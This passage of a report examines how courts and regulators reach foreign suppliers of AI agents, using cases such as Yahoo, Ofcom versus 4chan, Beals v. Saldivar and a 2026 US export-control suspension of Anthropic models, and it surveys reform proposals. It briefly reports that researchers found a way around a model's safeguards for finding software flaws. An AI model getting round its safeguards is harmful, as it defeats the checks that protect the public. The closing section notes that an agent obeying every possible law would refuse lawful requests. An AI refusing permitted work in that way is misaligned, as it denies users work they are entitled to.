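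The associations in the Yahoo case got most of what they wanted without collecting any penalty. People often cite the case to show that national orders stop at the border, but it shows this only for the money. The associations told the American judges that Yahoo was in substantial compliance, and kept the order so that they could return to the Paris court if the company went back to its "old ways". It is impossible to know whether the order or bad publicity changed Yahoo's policy. Yahoo also had a subsidiary in Paris, which gave it a reason to care about French courts, whereas the Toronto company has no similar reason to care about Austrian ones.

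The experts' findings remain more relevant than the litigation. A supplier can no longer plausibly argue that obeying one country's law means imposing it on everyone, and an agent's supplier can use billing addresses as well as IP addresses to tell where its clients are.

### Britain's unpaid online safety fines

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is having much the same experience as the French associations. It has imposed £520,000 in penalties on 4chan, an American message board, over age checks, its assessment of illegal content and its terms of service. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that 4chan and another forum asked a court in Washington to stop Ofcom. The judge dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity.

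Ofcom still has no way to collect from 4chan. According to 4chan's lawyer, the judge observed that enforcing a penalty would probably mean going to an American court, where 4chan could defend itself (Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). Byrne answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… spin your wheels*).

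In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Online Safety Act. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a political blog's account of her testimony that four of the non-paying sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. Byrne calls this a defeat, and the fines have failed as a way of raising money. But a site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes most British children to whatever Ofcom objected to, though British adults lose access too. Byrne also supports two bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders, which would make this kind of enforcement riskier for the regulator.

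### Would Ontario recognise an Austrian judgment?

A private judgment has better prospects abroad than a fine, but no general duty obliges one country to enforce another's. Two conventions negotiated at the Hague Conference create such a duty among their members:

| | 2005 Choice of Court Convention | 2019 Judgments Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which judgments it covers | Those of a court that the parties chose as the only one to hear their disputes | Civil and commercial judgments with one of a list of connections to the country that gave them |
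| Some of its members | The EU, Britain, Mexico, Singapore, Switzerland | The EU, Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay |
| Exclusions that matter for AI agents | Consumer contracts, employment contracts, personal injury | Defamation, privacy, most intellectual property; tax and administrative matters |

Canada belongs to neither convention, and the United States has signed both but not ratified them. Even if Canada joined, the 2005 convention would not help the Vienna client, because she is a consumer and never chose the Vienna courts.

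The 2019 convention would only partly help her. It covers a contract judgment given in the country where the defendant had to perform, if the defendant had a purposeful and substantial connection with that country. Her contract claim should qualify. For a non-contractual claim for physical injury, the act that caused the harm must have taken place in the court's country, and the company could argue that it acted in Toronto. The guesthouse's Polish judgment would be harder to enforce under the convention because the injury rule does not cover purely financial loss. Members may still enforce judgments that the convention does not require them to enforce.

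Canadian judges already do so, without any treaty. Under the common law that applies in Ontario, a court will generally enforce a foreign judgment if:

1. the foreign court had a real and substantial connection with the dispute or the defendant, or the defendant accepted its jurisdiction;
2. the judgment is final and, in most cases, for a definite sum of money;
3. it is not a tax, a fine or another penalty;
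4. the defendant cannot show fraud, an unfair procedure or a conflict with Canadian public policy.

A judge asked to enforce a foreign decision does not try the case again. In *Beals v. Saldivar* (2003), an Ontario couple had sold a building lot in Florida for US$8,000. The buyers sued over a mix-up about which lot it was, the couple stopped defending the case, and a Florida jury awarded US$260,000. With interest, the debt had grown to about C$800,000 by the time of the Ontario trial. The Supreme Court of Canada enforced the judgment by six votes to three, although the award was far out of proportion to the sale price. A Toronto supplier that ignores a letter from a Viennese court therefore risks having an Austrian judgment enforced against it in Ontario.

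The Vienna client should pass this test. She was injured in Vienna by a service the company sold there, and the judgment compensates her instead of punishing the company. The company's best objection is that she agreed to sue in Toronto. An Ontario judge might take that seriously, but in *Douez v. Facebook* (2017) the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold a Facebook user in British Columbia to a clause that sent her privacy claim to California. The majority gave weight to the unequal bargaining power between a consumer and a large company.

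She must also act in time. Ontario's courts have held that a creditor normally has two years from the end of any appeal abroad. British Columbia lets creditors register Austrian judgments under a statute, which is simpler than suing on them, but Ontario does not.

### Pressure through other businesses and regulators

An authority that cannot reach the supplier may be able to reach a business the supplier depends on. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most burdensome for the authority and for people who have done nothing wrong. They can stop a service, but they seldom compensate anyone.

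A **local representative** costs the authority almost nothing, because the supplier has to appoint and pay for one. But a company willing to ignore the law can ignore this duty too. In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator announced a fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses, for having no representative in the EU. That left the regulator with a fine to collect from a company abroad.

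**App stores** are a better target because there are only two large ones, and their owners, Apple and Google, both have companies in the EU. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, after its maker had ignored a request to withdraw the app from German stores. Such a report obliges a store to review the app but not to remove it. Even if a store removes an app, clients can keep using the service through its website.

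Cutting off payments hurts a subscription business more. The American gambling laws that Antigua challenged at the WTO did little to stop foreign betting sites until 2006, when Congress made it a crime for unlawful gambling businesses to accept most payments and required banks and card networks to block them. PartyGaming, a large online poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American customers' bets as soon as the president signed the law. But such a law takes years to pass, and card companies will not block a client's €30 payment merely because a regulator in Vienna asks.

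A **hosting firm** can take a service offline everywhere, but that also cuts off clients in countries that don't object to it. Suppliers can also recover quickly. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, under its own terms and not on a state's order, and Parler was back with another host about five weeks later. If Irish authorities forced the Toronto company off its rented servers, it could probably move to servers in another country within days.

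**Blocking by location** requires every internet provider in the country to cooperate, unless the supplier does the blocking itself. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered providers to block the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. X appointed one, paid fines of 28.6 million reais (about US$5 million) and returned in October. The block worked because X had a large market to lose. It also left some 20 million people without the service, so a court would be unlikely to order one over a single wrong dose.

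**Cooperation between regulators** takes the most staff time, but it is the only method here that involves a regulator with direct power over the supplier. After hackers published the data of people using Ashley Madison, a dating site for those seeking affairs, the Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners jointly investigated its owner, a Toronto company. In 2016, a little over a year after the breach, the company signed binding commitments with both. Austria could ask Health Canada, which regulates medical software, to look at the agent's dosing function. Health Canada would act under Canadian law, though, so this works only where the two countries object to the same thing.

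### The American order of June 2026

A supplier's home country does not need any of these methods. On 9 June 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic released two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent a letter on 12 June using export control powers to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

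Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Yahoo's experts faced an easier version of this problem in 2000, since an IP address may show where a user is but not her nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for getting round Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it, arguing that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws. It developed a new safeguard while it made its case.

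The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations with government approval (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

Anthropic obeyed a single letter at once, while 4chan still refuses to pay Ofcom. Anthropic's offices, staff and money are in the United States, and it could not block American users and carry on elsewhere. The strength of the companies' legal arguments had little to do with the difference.

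The order also reached businesses that had never dealt with the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and warns that such an order can cover access through other companies' tools and autonomous agents. If the Toronto company had built its agent on Fable 5, the client in Vienna would have lost the service for 19 days unless the company switched models, although neither Canada nor Austria had objected. The US government can therefore stop a foreign supplier that rents an American model, even if it regulates neither the supplier nor its clients. That power does not help the Vienna client, because Washington will not withdraw a model over a €4,000 injury in Austria.

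### Collecting the €4,000

Suppose the Austrian judgment is final and the company has not paid. The costs and times in this table are rough estimates:

| Route | Cost to the client | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the company and enclose the judgment | Almost nothing | Weeks | The company may not answer |
| Seize money that a business in the EU owes the company | A few hundred euros, more with a local lawyer | Two to six months | Finding out who owes it money |
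| Sue on the judgment in Ontario's Small Claims Court | A few hundred euros in fees and translation, and perhaps €2,000 more with a lawyer | Under a year if the company does not defend, longer if it does | The Toronto clause, and the lawyer's bill |
| Complain to a regulator | Nothing | Months or years | It will not get her the €4,000 |

She should start with the letter. A company that wants to keep selling in Austria has some reason to settle, and so does any insurer it has.

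Seizing money in the EU is the most promising route if the letter fails. The company collects €30 a month from each European client, and that money usually passes through an app store or a payment processor on its way to Toronto. If an Irish or Luxembourg firm owes the company a payout, the client can ask a court there to direct the money to her instead. EU rules make her Austrian judgment enforceable in every member state even though the debtor is Canadian. She will need to find out which firm handles the payments, and her card statement may show this.

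The Ontario route is more certain, because the company's assets are there, but it is barely worth the money. The Small Claims Court hears claims of up to C$50,000, so it can hear hers, which is about C$6,500, and she can appear without a lawyer. If she hires one, the court normally cannot award her more than 15% of the claim, about €600, toward the cost. After paying a lawyer €2,000, she would keep roughly €2,600 of her €4,000, and she would lose money if the company's objection to the Austrian court succeeded.

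The same calculation favours the guesthouse. Its €20,000 is also within the Small Claims Court's limit, and a lawyer would cost it little more than she would pay.

If the Irish subsidiary had signed the client's contract, she could have collected in Ireland and used the European Small Claims Procedure, a mostly written process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. That procedure requires at least one party to live or be based in a member state other than the court's, so an Austrian suing a Canadian company in Vienna cannot use it.

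## Proposals for settling the question

Most of the main proposals address only one of four questions about an AI agent, and none would settle all four. The questions are who may regulate the agent, which court may hear a dispute, whose law that court applies and whether anyone can enforce the result.

| Proposal | Who supports it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A convention on parallel lawsuits | The Hague Conference's members, who decide in 2027 whether to continue | Which court hears a dispute |
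| Model contract terms and a text on digital platforms | UNCITRAL | The content of some business contracts |
| Recognition of the supplier's home licence | The EU for services within it; five Asian countries at the WTO, for human professionals | Who may regulate |
| The client's law with a compulsory local representative | The EU and South Korea, in laws already in force | Who may regulate and, in part, enforcement |
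| One federal AI law in the United States | The Trump administration | Who may regulate within the United States |
| Identities for agents | The Chinese government, software companies and academics | Who the parties are |
| Agents that work out the applicable law | Academics only | None of the four directly |

### The Hague Conference's slow timetable

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is the natural place to write common conflict-of-laws rules, but its members have so far asked its staff only to monitor AI and automated contracting. Under the HCCH's decisions of March 2026, if the staff's 2027 report recommends more, such as a framework of conflict rules, governments will first consider the cost and what UNCITRAL is already doing. The HCCH also gives its existing expert groups priority over this work when it allocates staff.

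The HCCH's January report lists some ways to decide which law governs organisations that run on shared software with no head office. A court could look to where the core developers are, to a choice-of-law clause written into the code, or to the country most closely connected with the organisation's activities. The same factors might help with an agent that nobody admits to running. They would add nothing for the Toronto company, because its location is already known.

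The Conference has made more progress on a draft convention on parallel proceedings, which are lawsuits over the same dispute in two countries. Suppose the Vienna client sues at home for her €4,000, and the company asks an Ontario court to declare that it owes her nothing. Both courts could go ahead and reach opposite results. If the convention covered her claim, it would give them a shared rule for which case should continue. It would not determine which country's law applies, and it would bind only countries that joined.

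In 2027 HCCH members will decide whether to send the draft to a Special Commission, a negotiating meeting of governments that would take place that October or November. A diplomatic conference and national ratifications would have to follow. In *A few takeaways from the Conclusions & Decisions of the HCCH* (2026), Celis notes that the draft still has many square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

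The Conference's work on a topic can end without a convention. The Conference began a project on surrogacy and legal parentage in 2010 and produced a draft convention, but in March 2026 governments decided not to take it further. Celis also points out that a topic can return. Members dropped a project on protection orders in 2018 and revived it in 2026 at Britain's request. Neither example suggests that there will be a convention on AI agents before the 2030s.

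### What UNCITRAL decided in July 2026

UNCITRAL's member governments met in New York from 29 June to 10 July 2026. UNCITRAL's press release lists digital platforms and automated contracting among the areas in which they decided on future work, but does not describe that work. *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by staff of ICLRC, a Russian research centre, who attended as observers, gives more detail.

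Governments told UNCITRAL's secretariat to help the European Law Institute and other experts develop model contract terms for automated contracting. The institute had proposed such terms to complement the 2024 model law, according to UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026). The institute's existing draft covers only contracts between businesses. If the travel firm in Vienna subscribed to the Toronto company's agent, the two could use such terms to agree who pays for a booking that neither expected.

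The UNCITRAL secretariat had offered to draft a legal text on platforms so that governments could decide in 2027 whether to give it to a working group. UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on digital platforms and private law* (2026) outlines rules for the contract between a platform's operator and each user. They would cover changes to the terms, the user's data, penalties for breaking the platform's rules, and the operator's liability for other companies' services on the platform. Consumer and data protection laws would take priority.

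If the agent found the freelancer through an online marketplace, this text could protect him from unfair penalties by the marketplace. It would not govern his €300 contract with the client or decide which country's law applies to either contract. The question of applicable law may come up at joint sessions on platforms, payments and digital collateral, which ICLRC reports that UNCITRAL and the Hague Conference planned for Vienna in November 2026 and The Hague in January 2027. AI agents are not a separate topic in that programme.

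The people who most need a clear rule, such as the Vienna client, get little from any of this because delegates wanted the work on platforms to exclude consumer transactions. UNCITRAL could fairly reply that its mandate is international commerce, and that governments with very different consumer laws can still agree on business contracts. Uniform rules can also make the choice of law matter less. If Austria and Portugal both enacted the model law's rule on attribution, a court would probably treat the freelancer as hired by the client whichever country's law it applied. But that depends on countries enacting the same text and reading it the same way.

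### Recognising a licence or certificate from the supplier's country

The EU's country-of-origin rule works because member states largely trust one another's regulators. Other countries could create some of that trust by agreement. Under such an agreement, a Canadian authority would license or certify the Toronto company's agent, and Austria and New Jersey would accept its decision.

Article VII of the GATS already allows a country to recognise another's licences or certificates, by agreement or on its own initiative, without recognising everyone's. But it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar agreement or to show that their own certificates deserve the same treatment. If the EU accepted Canadian certificates for agents that calculate doses, India could ask it to consider Indian ones.

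India has been pressing for better use of Article VII, together with Bangladesh, the Kyrgyz Republic, Nepal and Pakistan. An earlier proposal aimed at sharing information and building capacity, according to *Services meetings focus on LDCs, remittance costs and environmental services classification*, in the newsletter of SUFE, a Shanghai university. In June 2026 the five countries asked for a workshop on the recognition measures that members have reported, and the WTO's services council agreed to hold one later in the year. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Work on Professional Qualifications, LDC Services Trade* (2026) reports their assurance that the exercise would create no new obligations. In October they proposed technical assistance to help poorer countries take part in recognition (WTO, 2026).

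These papers concern human professionals, and there appears to be no equivalent for AI agents. Recognition is slow even for people. CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU, has had a procedure for recognising professional qualifications since 2017, but its first result, for architects, came in October 2024. The EU's internal rules on qualifications are much older, yet a European Commission assessment of February 2026 found that procedures were long and complex and that member states applied the rules unevenly. *Skills portability initiative* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) summarises the findings and describes the reform the Commission planned in response.

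Mutual recognition may be easier for software than for people, because a regulator can run the same version of an agent through thousands of test cases but cannot do that with every doctor. CETA's protocol on product testing also offers a better model than professional licences. Under it, a Canadian laboratory can certify that a toy or a machine meets EU rules, and the EU accepts the certificate. The protocol lists medical devices among the products that the two sides may add later. The AI Act similarly allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to check high-risk systems.

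Under this proposal, Austria would need to trust Canadian testing but not Canadian rules, which would make an agreement much easier to negotiate. The company could have its agent's dosing function tested in Toronto against EU requirements. The certificate would go out of date if the company changed the underlying model, so the agent would need retesting after major updates. The certificate would also not replace a medical licence, so New Jersey could accept every test result and still require a licensed doctor to give the advice.

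### The client's law and a local representative

The EU and South Korea already apply their own AI and data laws to foreign suppliers and make some of them appoint a local representative, who often has no duty to pay an injured person. A stronger rule would cover every company that supplies AI agents to the country and make the representative, or its insurer, liable for judgments against the company.

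In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation on harm that AI systems cause in the EU. It would have made operators of high-risk systems liable without fault and required them to carry insurance. The Commission instead proposed the narrower AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

European motor insurance already works across borders in much this way. An insurer must have a claims representative in every member state, so an Austrian injured by a Polish driver in Poland can claim against the driver's insurer from Austria, in German. If the Toronto company's insurer had to do the same, the Vienna client could collect her €4,000 without an Ontario lawyer, and the guesthouse owner could pursue her claim in Polish.

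The cost would fall heavily on small suppliers. A company with six Austrian clients at €30 a month earns €2,160 a year from them, and a representative that had to pay for injuries might well charge more than that. The company would probably then close its Austrian service. Allowing one representative for the whole EU, as the GDPR already does, would spread the cost. Insurers could also set premiums according to what an agent can do, so a supplier whose agent only drafts emails should pay very little.

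A supplier that ignores the duty would remain a problem, as it is today. App stores could help by asking for proof of insurance before listing an agent, though a company that sells only through its own website would escape that check. Still, this proposal would do the most for both claimants in the example because it deals with how they collect the money.

### One federal rule in the United States

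Suppliers with American clients complain that each state has its own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 revived the idea.

A federal law of this kind might change less than its supporters expect. The Illinois ban on AI therapy and Delaware's bar on granting licenses to software are laws about AI, so Congress would probably override them. New Jersey's medical licensing law applies to everyone, and the House text exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. The client in New Jersey would then keep the same protection, and the company would still need a licensed doctor.

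Congress could go further and create a federal route to approval. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber of medicines if the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised it and the client's state allowed it, so the state would still have the final decision.

State legislators object that Congress would be removing protections without replacing them. They can also point to Utah and Illinois, whose opposite approaches to AI therapy let the country compare results. Suppliers reply that large companies can follow fifty changing sets of rules but small ones can't. Their argument is strongest for technical requirements, such as how to label AI output, because differences between states in these rules protect nobody in particular.

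A federal rule could leave injured clients worse off. Federal law already bars states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this ban also blocked many state-law injury claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. If Congress treated medical AI agents the same way, federal approval of an agent could block the New Jersey client's claim over a wrong dose.

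### Identities that lead to a responsible party

The guesthouse owner can't use any of these rules until she knows whom to sue. Her booking system may show only that a computer in an Irish data centre cancelled her summer bookings. Several groups therefore want agents to have an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or company.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies selling identity software mostly want every agent registered and tied to a named sponsor. Some researchers would add a public track record for each agent. The paper argues that monitoring, reputation and technical limits are all useful, but that only a reliable way to trace an act to a definite legal person gives an injured person someone to sue.

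China has built a national system on this principle, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. Several of the people who describe it work for the organisations behind it. It works as follows:

1. The agent's owner proves who she is, once, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. She registers each agent with a second service, controlled by the State Information Center, another government body. It knows her only by a pseudonym.
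3. The agent signs its requests to any website that demands this. The website can check that the agent is registered but does not learn whose it is.
4. If the agent causes harm, an authority with legal power to do so must make both bodies disclose what they hold, because neither can identify the owner alone.

The design protects owners from platforms and advertisers better than a public register would, but it protects them much less from the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops a government from compelling both bodies, though they think having to approach two agencies leaves a record. They also accept that the identified owner is not always the person responsible, since someone can register an agent in another person's name.

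A Chinese identity would not carry over to Europe, for both legal and political reasons. EU countries must recognise one another's official electronic identity schemes but need not recognise China's. The EU is also introducing a digital wallet that people hold themselves and that lets them choose what to reveal each time. He and colleagues think the choice of system depends on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state, and they expect the market for agents to split between countries with and without firm legal limits on government.

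The practical difficulty would be just as great. If the agent that cancelled the bookings had a Chinese identity, a Polish judge could not order two Chinese agencies to name its owner. The judge would have to ask China for help under a treaty and wait. A supplier active in both markets would probably give its agents two identities.

A digital identity could give a court the facts it needs to determine the applicable law, though it doesn't select that law itself. For the freelancer's contract, a court would need to know the client's country before her name, and a digital wallet could show that she lives in Austria without revealing anything else. According to the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the European Law Institute proposed in December 2025 that the two organizations jointly study the conflict-of-laws problems of digital identity tokens.

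The bigger design problem is that the responsible party changes from one act to the next. If an agent's identity named only the client, the guesthouse owner would go to the wrong person, so the identity should be traceable to both the client and the supplier.

### Agents that work out which law applies

Some academics propose that agents determine and follow the applicable law themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to comply with the law, whether or not the law formally binds software. For example, an agent would refuse to make a fraudulent claim in an advertisement because the law forbids human sellers from making one.

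An agent that works across borders must first determine which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, and the homes of the developer, the deployer, the user and the people affected. They suggest that an agent could choose among these using location data, information about the user and any contract that specifies the governing law. It could then consult a regularly updated database of each country's rules. Developers could also write rules on jurisdiction into the agent's standing instructions.

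In the running example, the agent would ask the Vienna client where she is before answering her question about the medicine. It would find that Austria reserves individual medical advice to doctors, give her only the information on the packet and offer to book an appointment. That would have prevented the €4,000 injury, whereas a court could act only after it happened. For the guesthouse, the agent would not need to choose a country's law, because cancelling a stranger's bookings without permission is likely to be unlawful almost everywhere.

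The law doesn't let an agent choose freely among the candidate countries, because the connecting factor that determines which country's law applies changes with the issue. An agent that picked one country for a whole task would often be wrong, so it would have to analyse each act separately.

It also matters who writes the instructions. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction counts. The Toronto company would have an interest in telling its agent to follow Ontario law. An agent that instead tried to obey every law that might apply would refuse many lawful requests, and sometimes it could not comply at all because two countries' laws would require opposite things.

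An agent's own assessment of which law applies could still be useful, and it would have the same status as a lawyer's advice. Companies already ask lawyers which rules to follow, although the advice does not bind a court and the company remains liable if it is wrong. Kolt and colleagues present compliance with the law as a minimum standard that would complement regulation, and they recognise that agents will need testing on whether they identify the right jurisdiction. Decided cases such as *Pammer* and DrSmile could supply test questions with known answers. No EU court has yet ruled on a supplier that merely ticks "all countries" in an app store, so testers would have no known answer for that case.
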